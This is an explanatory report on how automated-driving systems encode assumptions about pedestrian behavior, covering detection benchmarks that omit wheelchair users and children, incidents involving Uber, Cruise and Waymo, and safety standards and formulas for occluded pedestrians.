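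A developer who trains a detector on the ten benchmark types gives it images in which wheelchair users have no box. Ordinary training treats anything without a box as background, so if the detector reports a pedestrian there, the training process counts an error and makes such reports less likely. Developers can prevent this by excluding those areas from training. nuScenes did something similar for bicycle racks, where annotators had not marked each bicycle. It removed the laser points inside racks during training and ignored racks in scoring. It describes no such step for wheelchairs.

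Scoring has the same bias. A detector loses no points for missing every wheelchair user in nuScenes, because the benchmark has no record of them, but it can lose points for false alarms if it reports them as pedestrians. With so few examples, neither effect would be visible in a final score. Merging wheelchair users into "pedestrian" would remove the penalty for detecting them, but 503 boxes would still have almost no influence on the average. A separate class would have much more influence, because the main score is an average over classes and wheelchair users would count for as much as cars. However, a score based on so few examples would be unreliable.

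Since 2020, the benchmark has also measured how much a planner's decisions change when it receives a detector's output instead of human labels. This measure is closer to what matters for safety, but it can't reveal an error about a person who is missing from the human labels.

Benchmarks influence research because researchers tend to work on what they can compare. Fong and colleagues recall that KITTI, an earlier driving dataset, had separate rankings for each object type and difficulty level, but most papers reported only results for cars at medium difficulty.

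### How well do detectors find unusual pedestrians?

When researchers do give wheelchair users a label, detectors can find them fairly well. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal parking lot and labeled about 28,000 images. They trained seven detectors on nine categories of people. The table gives the lowest and highest scores for most of these categories. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the people, labels them correctly and places the boxes accurately.

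| Person | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| No mobility aid | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| Using a cane | 4.7 | 14.0 |
| Walking with a walker | 8.4 | 52.2 |
| Resting with a walker | 37.6 | 53.9 |
| In a self-propelled wheelchair | 34.9 | 72.2 |
| Pushing an empty wheelchair | 12.7 | 44.2 |
| Pushing someone in a wheelchair, as a group | 42.2 | 74.4 |

Every detector did better on people in self-propelled wheelchairs than on people with no mobility aid, so a basic difficulty in detecting wheelchairs doesn't explain why the nuScenes makers left them out.

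The very low scores for canes are less alarming than they look. A cane is thin, and the detectors often confused cane users with pedestrians who had no aid. A car that makes this mistake still detects a person. The error matters at the next stage, if the forecaster predicts that the cane user will cross the road as fast as anyone else.

These results probably overstate how well the detectors work. The volunteers were graduate students acting out scenarios, not people who use mobility aids, and the researchers recorded all the training and test videos in one parking lot on one day. The camera was on a four-meter pole, so it had a better view than a camera on a car would.

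Posture also affects whether a detector finds someone. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on images of pedestrians in European cities and compared how often they found people in different poses and with different joints hidden. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or the head. Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest people overall and also had the smallest gaps between groups, so a developer didn't have to choose between accuracy and fairness. The study didn't test wheelchairs or strollers, but a stroller or loaded bicycle often hides part of the legs of the person behind it, which could plausibly make that person harder to detect.

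The nuScenes benchmark can't show whether detectors miss children more often than adults. Annotators labeled the two groups separately, but the benchmark merges them, so a detector that finds nearly all adults and few children could still rank well. The simulated car of Bennaceur and colleagues failed to brake properly in cases that included small children. Even specialized datasets can leave children out. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) collected images to help automated vehicles distinguish manual from powered wheelchairs, but excluded 116 web images because they showed children. Protecting children's privacy is a good reason to exclude them, but it makes the dataset a poor guide to how a model will handle a child in a wheelchair.

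The same team dropped 75 of Liu and colleagues' images because its annotators saw powered wheelchairs where the original descriptions said self-propelled. Both groups had set out to describe wheelchair users carefully, but their types didn't match.

### Repairs to the list

The simplest repair is to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, as Uber did after the crash. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a comment on an early press account, the safety engineer Ladkin (2019) pointed out that the old design was incompatible with the simple rule that any object on course to hit the car is a danger, whatever it is.

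Such a rule needs no types, but the software must recognize when it is still tracking the same object, which is hard. In one of Liu and colleagues' test videos, annotators marked 35 separate tracks. The best combination of detector and tracking program produced 451, and others produced more than a thousand. In a second video, with 17 real tracks, the best combination produced 34. Each time a tracker mistakes someone it has already tracked for a new person, it loses that person's history, just as Uber's software did.

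Past positions also help only with predicting people who are already moving. If a man is standing at the curb, a forecast based on his past positions alone will predict that he stays there. To allow for his stepping out, the software has to classify him as a type of object that can start moving. The best argument for having types is that they let the software predict movement before the car has detected any.

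A second approach keeps the types but lets an annotator record more about each person. *CAR* (2021), an early example, has yes-or-no attributes for whether a pedestrian is using a vehicle such as a wheelchair, pushing or dragging something, carrying something, or blind. A labeling standard from ASAM, an automotive standards body, lets annotators record relations between objects, such as a pedestrian and a bicycle. With either method, an annotator can record that a woman is a pedestrian and has a bicycle. But somebody still has to think of each attribute. *CAR* has one for impaired hearing, but defines it by headphones or other items that block sound, not by disability, so a deaf person with nothing over her ears would count as hearing normally.

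Occupancy prediction goes further by predicting mainly which parts of space are full. The software divides the scene into a three-dimensional grid and predicts the contents of each cell, now or at a future moment. A full cell is unsafe to enter even if the software can't identify what fills it. This would protect a wheelchair user for whom a detector had no type, at least while she stayed still. But predicting which cells she will fill in two seconds again requires an assumption about how she moves. The usual benchmarks also use types. Two that Fong and colleagues describe, Occ3D-nuScenes and OpenOcc, label each cell by type and build on the nuScenes annotations.

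*Open-set* recognition lets a classifier report that an object matches none of its types, and *open-vocabulary* recognition lets it use ordinary-language descriptions that were not on a fixed list, such as "a person pushing a bicycle". *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* presents a system that gives a general vision-language model Waymo's written rules for labeling pedestrians. One part of the system finds people, and another checks the results against the rules and sends errors back for correction. The system followed the rules better than earlier methods but made some of the errors that a human annotator might. In one scene, it corrected one cyclist mislabeled as a pedestrian but missed another.

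*CorrMem* tests a system that remembers earlier corrections. On 30 Waymo images, its gains were larger for cyclists than for pedestrians. The researchers suggest that this is because the same questions keep coming up, such as whether someone is getting on or off a bicycle. Both systems are for labeling images, and the first is too slow to run in a car. Better descriptions would help a car only if its forecaster could use them. A forecaster that accepts only "pedestrian" or "cyclist" would lose the extra detail in a description like "a person pushing a bicycle".

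### Does end-to-end learning remove the problem?

An *end-to-end* driving model is a neural network that learns to turn sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands. Engineers don't have to give it a list of types or goals, so nobody has to decide whether a pedestrian in the middle of the block can have the goal of crossing. This removes some faults, because the model has no label that can flip back and forth and erase a person's history, and no rule that fixes the chance of a crossing at zero. It can therefore learn from new examples without anyone having to notice and rewrite such a rule.

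The main objection is that the assumption moves into the training data. A model that learns from recorded driving learns what people did in those recordings, and some people are hardly in them. Suppose that a group makes up a share f of the training examples, and that the model's error on them is k times its error L on everyone else. The average error is then

(1 − f) · L + f · k · L = L · [1 + f · (k − 1)]

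Wheelchairs make up about 0.04 percent of the boxes in nuScenes. If wheelchair users made up the same share of a model's training examples, and its error on them were ten times its error on everyone else, its average error would be only 0.36 percent higher than if the error on both groups were equally low. Training that minimizes the average error would do little to close such a gap.

People also choose which recordings to use. Waymo searched its driving data for interesting interactions, such as merges, lane changes and unprotected turns. Expert drivers collected the nuScenes data, and pedestrians probably rarely surprise experts at the last moment. A model trained to imitate these drivers would have few examples of how to respond.

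The objection is largely right that the assumption moves into the training data, but a gap in the data limits a system less strictly than a missing goal does. A network trained on many people and many obstacles may slow down for a wheelchair user even if its training data included none, because a wheelchair user resembles both. A rule that leaves out a goal can't generalize this way. How often networks do so for rare kinds of people has to be measured separately, since a good average score doesn't show it.

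The drawback is that the assumption becomes harder to find. In a car with separate stages, an engineer can read the list of goals or test the planner with her own forecast. If an end-to-end model has no separate forecast, she can do neither and has to infer the assumption from how the car drives. Some researchers put readable parts back in. DriveLM, one of the projects that Fong and colleagues describe, adds questions and answers about objects and routes to nuScenes so that a driving model can learn to answer them. This makes the model easier to question, but people again decide which questions are worth asking.

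### Writing the assumptions down

Another approach is to record the assumptions that designers will make about behavior. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, propose a method for recording them before anyone writes an automated car's software. Engineers and lawyers start from a source such as the traffic code and work out what it requires in a particular scene. They write this as formal facts and rules, and link each rule to the reasoning behind it. A program then checks that the rules are consistent and determines which maneuvers they permit.

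The researchers tried it on the German rule that drivers must let pedestrians cross at a marked crossing if they evidently intend to use it. The law doesn't define how a driver can recognize this intention, so the team assumed that a pedestrian near the crossing intends to cross. The steps in their formal version are roughly as follows.

1. If the car detects the road markings and the sign, and is near them, there is a valid crossing.
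2. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
3. If the pedestrian intends to cross, the car stops.

In the first test scene, a pedestrian stood beside the crossing, and the rules made the car stop. In the second, the pedestrian stood on the sidewalk a little closer to the car and crossed before the marked area. This pedestrian no longer counted as near the crossing, so the rules assigned them no intention to cross. The car kept its lane and speed and hit the pedestrian. The rules were consistent, but they had the same flaw as Uber's rule about crosswalks.

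Because the team had written the assumption down as a separate rule, they could see at once which step had failed. Salem and colleagues argue that engineers who translate traffic law directly into mathematics bury such assumptions in the formulas. Writing the assumptions out is an advantage, but the method didn't discover the problem by itself. The researchers thought of the second scene, and a team that never imagined a pedestrian crossing beside the markings would have recorded the assumption without testing it. The trial was also small. It covered two scenes and part of one country's traffic law, and people had to enter the description of each scene by hand.

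The team corrected the rules by dropping the condition about the pedestrian's exact position. German courts have sometimes allowed pedestrians to cross beside the markings, so the change has some legal support. But it makes the car stop for everyone standing on the sidewalk near a crossing, including people only waiting for a friend. The researchers suggest including the pedestrian's posture in the rules, which would add an assumption about how people stand when they are about to cross.

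## Do other driverless-vehicle incidents show the same failure?

Other driverless vehicles have hit people or broken traffic rules since the crash in Tempe, but a hidden assumption about people may not explain every incident. To test that explanation, it helps to ask whether the design depended on a belief about what people do, whether that belief led to what the vehicle did, and whether the outcome would have been different without it.

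The Tempe crash meets all three criteria, because the car drove on after a mistaken forecast and would probably have braked in time with a better forecast. An incident that doesn't meet them may be just as serious, but engineers would have to fix a different problem.

### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that owned the car, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and it also hired a law firm. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' findings into a timeline.

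The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light changed, a woman started to cross the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and she ended up in the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started driving toward the side of the road with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

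According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either kept the car still after a collision or pulled it out of traffic, depending on factors such as who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. It classified this impact as a side collision, so the car moved again to pull over. Cruise says its updated software would have kept the car still.

The classification clearly caused the dragging, but it concerned where something had hit the car, not how people behave. The woman had no choice about where she landed after a Nissan threw her, so even if the designers assumed that people don't end up under cars, that was not an assumption about behavior. The pullover therefore fails the first question. Better forecasts of pedestrian behavior would not have prevented the dragging, but a rule against moving after any collision with a person might have, if the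 software had recognized that the car had hit someone.

The car's behavior in the seconds before the impact fits this failure better. While the woman was crossing its lane, the Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the car's forecasts for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but Exponent found that the software "did not consider" that possibility. In effect, it forecast both paths without allowing for what would happen if they met. Exponent said the failure to anticipate that she might come back into the car's lane was a contributing factor.

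Without this assumption, the car could have slowed down earlier, but it didn't need to anticipate anything to avoid her. Exponent calculated that braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented contact. The car sent its first braking command about half a second after she entered the lane and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. Cruise's recall report says the car "braked aggressively", but Koopman shows that the hard braking came after the impact.

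Cruise's software had also stopped tracking the woman reliably two seconds before the car hit her, so it had lost much of the information it needed to respond. Uber's software lost Elaine Herzberg's tracking history in a different way, with a similar effect. But Cruise's design was better in one respect, because when the software could no longer identify the woman, it still detected that something was in the road and braked in case it was a person.

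Some Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such a crash. The sequence was rare. Cruise estimated that its collision software could cause another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet that drove 5 million miles would have a 61 to 95 percent chance of having no such crash, so a clean record over that distance would be weak evidence that the software had no such fault. But the software did not need to recognize the whole sequence in advance, because a pedestrian who has stopped in traffic is a reason to slow down, whatever happens to her next.

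### The shuttle that stopped in Las Vegas

In November 2017, a delivery truck backed into a self-driving shuttle in Las Vegas during the shuttle's first hour of service. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are AI Learning Scenarios Unpredictable Enough?*, the shuttle, which was carrying eight passengers, detected the truck and stopped but did nothing else, and the truck driver kept reversing. The article argues that developers typically set up such systems for well-intentioned people who follow the rules.

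Stopping is enough to avoid a collision if the other driver also stops, so the shuttle's behavior is consistent with an assumption that the truck driver would stop. But it is equally consistent with a general rule to stop when in doubt, which requires no assumption about truck drivers and is, according to the article, a reasonable default for imperfect AI. The behavior alone doesn't establish which explanation is right.

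Sounding a horn might have prevented the crash, since it could have alerted the driver and carried little risk. Backing away might also have worked, though according to the article it would have been harder and more dangerous. Both responses make sense only if the design allows for a driver who doesn't see the shuttle or expects it to move. The crash is therefore a plausible example of a hidden assumption, but a much less certain one than Tempe.

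### Waymo and stopped school buses

When a school bus stops to load or unload children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. In Texas, as in other states, drivers have to stop and wait. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because the vehicles sometimes stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove past it while its signals were still active.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The software had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. While the car was yielding to a school bus, the software could calculate that the car might be in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. The features were not new, but the behavior appeared only with an August 2025 software release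 that changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do.

This is the closest match to Tempe. The software mistook a bus waiting for children for one that needed room to move, and by Waymo's account, this wrong prediction of the driver's goal led the car to drive on. The people at greatest risk were children who might have been crossing the road, not the driver whose intentions the software had mispredicted. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

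Waymo's fix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying still for a school bus. As Waymo describes it, the fix doesn't depend on correcting the forecast. That is a sensible precaution, because the car should wait even if the bus driver does seem to want to move.

Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, 2025, but the incidents continued. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district counted five more in November and another on December 1. Some of the November cars may not yet have had the update. Stronger evidence came a year later, when NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked and said that most of the incidents reported during its earlier investigation had happened after November 17. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo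 vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

The fix may still have had an effect. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, so a longer period afterward could contain more incidents even at a lower rate. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, although a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited.

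At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about a Waymo car in Austin on January 12. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other passenger vehicles passed the bus.

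Here the design relied on a belief about Waymo's own remote agent. The car resumed driving after the agent gave a wrong answer, and would presumably have stayed stopped after a correct one. Removing the August forecasting error would not have helped. Waymo could require a second check before a car passes a possible school bus, though cars would then sometimes wait unnecessarily. The incident also shows why a recall can fix the stated fault without ending the behavior that prompted the recall.

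### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a line of stopped traffic and hurried across the road between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo was going 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

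Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. Using a model, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is accurate, this is good evidence that the car reacted quickly. It is weaker evidence about the car's judgment before she appeared, because a cautious driver might have been going more slowly past a line of cars outside a school.

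A small difference in speed could have mattered a great deal. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph removes

17² − 6² = 253

and the square root of 253 is about 15.9. By this rough calculation, a car that started at 15 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching the girl. The real outcome would also have depended on where she was by then, but it would probably have been better.

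A design that expected children to run out between stopped cars might therefore have prevented the collision. But evidence is lacking that Waymo's design did not expect this. The software may have assigned a realistic probability to a hidden child and still chosen 17 mph because its designers considered the remaining risk acceptable. That would be a decision about how much risk to take, not a false belief about children. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough, given the time of day and the children nearby. To tell the two explanations apart, investigators would need to know what the software predicted before the girl came into view, as well as how quickly it braked afterward.

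### Rule-breaking by design

Designers can also be right about what people do and still build the wrong thing. In 2022, Tesla recalled driver-assistance software that it had deliberately programmed to roll through some stop signs, as many human drivers do. Tesla was right about how people drive and knew that its software copied them. The objection was to its decision to let the car break the rule, and more accurate information about human behavior would not have changed the design.

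A more recent complaint about Tesla may or may not be similar. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links, and the agency's summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

Even if the allegation is true, speeding alone would not be enough to establish the cause. Tesla might let its cars keep up with faster traffic, which would resemble the rolling stops. But the software might instead misread the signs or fail to recognize when a school zone is active. In that case, the speeding would be a mistake, and the comparison with 2022 would be wrong.

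### What can a good average hide?

None of these incidents shows that driverless cars are more dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers are. For Waymo, which publishes the most data, the evidence strongly suggests that they are less dangerous. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports seven crashes that involved a pedestrian and injured someone, compared with the 93 it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 93 percent. If the expected number of crashes is treated as exact, a standard calculation for rare events gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 85 to 97 percent for the reduction.

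The estimate of 93 includes a correction for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which make up 32 percent of the total according to national research. Without the correction, the estimate would be about 63, and Waymo's seven crashes would still be 89 percent fewer. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. None of the remaining uncertainties looks large enough to explain the difference.

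Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. The study found 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The newer result, from almost five times the distance, is close to that figure.

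Outside researchers have also found a large benefit for crashes of all kinds. Teoh and colleagues' *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers were. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the study covered about 50 million miles and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The overall difference ranged from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

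Driverless cars look safer in such comparisons partly because many of them are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger to injure. This accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often a crash caused an injury. Empty cars should matter much less in pedestrian crashes, where the person most likely to be hurt is outside the car.

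As with detector scores, the pedestrian average can hide a small group that gets no benefit. Suppose that wheelchair users would be involved in 2 percent (an invented figure) of the 93 crashes expected from human drivers, or about two crashes. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous to them as human drivers are, about two of its seven crashes would involve wheelchair users. If the cars were twice as dangerous to them, about four would. In either case, the overall reduction could still be 93 percent. Nothing in Waymo's figures suggests that its cars are this dangerous to wheelchair users, but a total of only seven crashes can't rule it out.

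An average over several years can also hide a fault introduced by one software release. The software with the school-bus error was in wide use for about two months. If the error had caused one additional pedestrian injury, Waymo's total would have risen from seven to eight, and the reduction would have fallen only from 92.5 to 91.4 percent. It actually caused no crashes, so it did not affect the comparison. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. This is the right way to match police data, but it leaves out every time a Waymo car passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

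Crash reports are also an imperfect guide to causes, because the companies that operate the cars write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions and checked the results against separate data on which parts of the vehicles had made contact. Those data showed 26 crashes in which the driverless car struck something, but the model classified only seven of them that way. A reader looking for a mistaken assumption about people would have to rely on the same descriptions, and would usually need the car's forecasts from the seconds before the crash to confirm it.

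## How much rule-breaking should a vehicle be designed to expect?

A car that allowed for everything a pedestrian might do would barely move, because anyone on the sidewalk could jump in front of it. Designers therefore have to decide which behavior to plan for. If they write the decision down, other people can at least check it.

### Putting limits in writing

In 2022, the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, issued Standard 2846-2022 on the assumptions behind automated driving. It has designers state limits on how other road users will move. For each of a set of driving situations, such as following a cyclist or approaching an intersection with a blocked view, designers work out which movements could bring another road user closer to the car. They then assume a limit for each movement, including speed, acceleration, braking and change of heading. For a pedestrian's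 speed, the limit has the form

v(t) ≤ v_max

where v(t) is her speed at time t and v_max is the highest speed that the designers consider *reasonably foreseeable*. In an overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) defines that term as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The EU's AI Act uses similar wording about the misuse of AI systems. IEEE's definition doesn't say how high the rate has to be. If one pedestrian in a million sprints into the road, that is a measurable rate, so a designer who leaves sprinters out needs another reason, such as the delay to traffic.

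The overview gives the limits as symbols, so designers have to find the numbers. A companion review of 30 technical documents contains a wide range of values for them to choose from. One source reports an average speed of 1.5 meters per second for pedestrians at a crosswalk. The highest figure, for people running across an intersection, is 12.4 meters per second, roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record.

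The standard also excludes errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that it does not guarantee safety in all scenarios. Uber could have assumed a high maximum speed for pedestrians and still failed in Tempe, because its software never labeled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that the standard neither specifies how the car should behave nor provides a procedure for checking that a car conforms. Salem and colleagues credit the standard with making assumptions explicit, but note that it leaves open how those assumptions should vary with where a car will drive.

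The list of situations contains assumptions too. In the overview, the main crossing scenario involves pedestrians in, near or entering a crosswalk, possibly against the signal. No separate scenario covers crossing in the middle of a block. IEEE says the list is not exhaustive, and a 2025 amendment added lane changes and more types of road users. But a designer who worked only from the original list could miss mid-block crossing, as Uber's software had four years earlier.

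### What three hours of video can establish

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to find the missing numbers. They used almost three hours of weekday drone video of a street with a 50 km/h speed limit on a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The video captured 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car as the automated one, looked for moments that matched one of four scenarios, and stored the measurements for that scenario. The researchers then took the maximum of each measurement as the limit of reasonably foreseeable behavior.

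They adapted the crossing scenario to cover people who cross without a crosswalk or signal. The program found 1,464 such cases involving pedestrians and 173 involving cyclists. The same person could appear in several cases, but crossing without a crosswalk was clearly normal on this street. The fastest pedestrian moved at 8.24 meters per second (about 30 km/h) and the fastest cyclist at 13.13 meters per second (about 47 km/h).

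A maximum from a small sample is a weak limit. If people's speeds are independent and come from the same population, the chance that the next person exceeds the highest of n earlier speeds is

1 / (n + 1)

With 1,464 pedestrians, the chance that the next one breaks the limit is 1 in 1,465. A fleet that met 10,000 pedestrians a day in this situation would meet about seven who broke it. The real chance is probably higher, because repeated appearances by the same person add less information than new people. A campus on a weekday also has few young children, so their behavior hardly affects the result. A maximum rests on one observation, which might be a sprinting student or a tracking error.

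Some of the limits are based on very little data. The program found only three cases of a pedestrian walking along the road in front of a car, so even under ideal conditions the next such pedestrian would have a 1 in 4 chance of braking harder than all three. Certad and colleagues warn that this limit may not be representative.

Software that assigns a pedestrian to the scenario for people beside the road has already assumed that she won't cross, and more data would not fix this problem. For that scenario, the program found 4,416 cases and a maximum sideways speed of only 0.22 meters per second. The scenario covers people whose paths are not expected to cross the car's, so it largely leaves out anyone who turns toward the road. A woman standing 1.5 meters from the car's path would need almost seven seconds to reach it at that speed, but less than a fifth of a second at the maximum speed for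 people crossing.

### A child behind a parked car

The choice of limit matters most when the car can't see the person. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked car and takes t seconds to reach the path of an approaching car traveling at speed v. If the approaching car is very close, it passes before she gets there. If it is far away, it has time to stop. The hardest case is in between, when the car is a distance vt away and would arrive at the same moment as the child. With a reaction time τ and constant braking a, the car needs a distance of

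vτ + v² / 2a

to stop. This is no more than vt only if

v ≤ 2a(t − τ)

Suppose a car takes half a second to react, then brakes at 6 meters per second squared, and a child is 1.5 meters from its path. If she walks out at 5 km/h, she reaches the path in 1.08 seconds, and the car can safely do about 25 km/h. If she runs at 10 km/h, she reaches it in 0.54 seconds. The car spends nearly all of that time reacting, so its safe speed falls to under 2 km/h. If the car can pass 3 meters away from her instead, its safe speed is again about 25 km/h.

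Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, developed a fuller version. Their model assumes that every hidden space big enough for a person contains someone who is about to cross. It checks whether that person could get in front of the car before the car has passed. If so, the car has to keep its speed below

√(τ²a² + 2as) − τa

where s is the distance to the point where their paths would meet. The researchers deliberately avoided worst-case values. They assumed a pedestrian speed of 1.6 meters per second (about 6 km/h), a reaction time of one second and braking of 6.5 meters per second squared. With those values, the formula permits about 24 km/h at a distance of 10 meters and 6 km/h at 2 meters.

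In one simulation, the car passed a large recreational vehicle at a distance of one meter on a street with a 50 km/h limit. It had to start slowing about 20 meters before reaching the vehicle, and its permitted speed briefly dropped below 1 meter per second. In a harder test, the car passed three such vehicles with 32.5 centimeters of clearance on a street with a 30 km/h limit. The extreme assumptions in the table combine slow reactions, black ice and pedestrians who sprint.

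| | No allowance for hidden people | Example assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest permitted speed (km/h) | No special limit | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| Average speed while passing (km/h) | 30 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| Time for the whole route (seconds) | 16.8 | 29.1 | 76.0 |

The researchers chose a hard case. Beside lower cars, a roof sensor could often detect that nobody was there, and a wider gap would remove most of the need to slow down. But even the slow car in their simulation could not avoid every collision, because children can run faster than 1.6 meters per second, jump out of a parked car, or run into the side of a car that has already stopped.

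Graubohm and colleagues conclude that their speed rule is not a suitable solution. A city could redesign the street so that people can't step out directly beside traffic, or the public could accept some of these collisions. The researchers argue that developers should not make that choice alone. Their argument is persuasive because any speed above a crawl leaves some children unprotected, and engineers have no technical way to determine how many are acceptable.

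Their model makes the choice look starker than it is. Assuming that every gap hides a child sets the probability at one, whatever the evidence. A designer could instead estimate how often people step out, and the estimate would be much higher outside a school in the morning than on an industrial road at night. Graubohm and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the remaining risk would require data on how often this happens.

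This kind of judgment was central to the collision in Santa Monica. With the braking and reaction time from the simplified example, a car going 17 mph can stop for a child who takes at least 1.1 seconds to reach its path. A child 1.5 meters away takes at least that long when walking, but only about half that long when running. Koopman told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that a careful human driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off before any emergency arose, or taken another route. Waymo's comparison with an attentive human driver may not address his point, because in the company's published tests of collision avoidance, the modeled human driver copies the car's behavior up to the moment of conflict. If Waymo used the same method here, the modeled human was also going 17 mph when the girl appeared.

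### What official tests assume

The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles include collision-avoidance tests with a pedestrian moving at 5 km/h. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, uses the same speed for a child emerging from behind a parked vehicle. Graubohm and colleagues point out that even young children can run twice as fast. In a simplified example, a car that passed the test at 25 km/h would have to slow to under 2 km/h to protect a child running at 10 km/h.

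A fixed test speed is useful because it makes results comparable, and because a car that can't stop for a walking child won't stop for a running one. But these tests measure how a car reacts after a child appears, and they don't show how much the car should slow down beforehand.

The EU rules also specify when a car must be able to avoid a pedestrian. The formula for the safe speed can be rearranged as

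t ≥ τ + v / 2a

Designers can use the inequality to limit the car's speed for a child who needs t seconds, or to determine which children a car at a given speed can be expected to avoid. The EU rules take the second approach. They require a car to avoid a collision at least when the pedestrian enters its path early enough. Faster cars are allowed more warning, so this threshold alone would excuse more collisions at higher speeds. The rules partly compensate for this with a general duty to minimize risk around hidden pedestrians and a requirement to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting someone who steps out from a hidden area. Graubohm and colleagues think the 20 km/h requirement is physically impossible to meet in some situations.

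### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

Another way to limit what a car has to expect is to ask who would be at fault in a collision. Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, took this approach in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines when a situation is dangerous and what each road user must then do, called the proper response. Road users are responsible for a collision if they failed to make the proper response. The researchers prove that if everyone responds properly, no collisions occur.

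The rule for following another car shows how such a proof depends on assumptions. If both cars are traveling at speed v, and the car behind does not speed up while it reacts, the minimum safe gap is

vτ + v² / 2b − v² / 2B

where b is the braking that the car behind will apply and B is the hardest braking that it expects from the car in front. German regulations allow designers to assume that B is at most 10 meters per second squared, according to IEEE. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and b equal to 5, the gap is then about 24 meters. A designer who assumed that the car in front would also brake at no more than 5 would get 14 meters. The mathematics is equally valid either way, but 14 meters is too short if the car in front makes an emergency stop.

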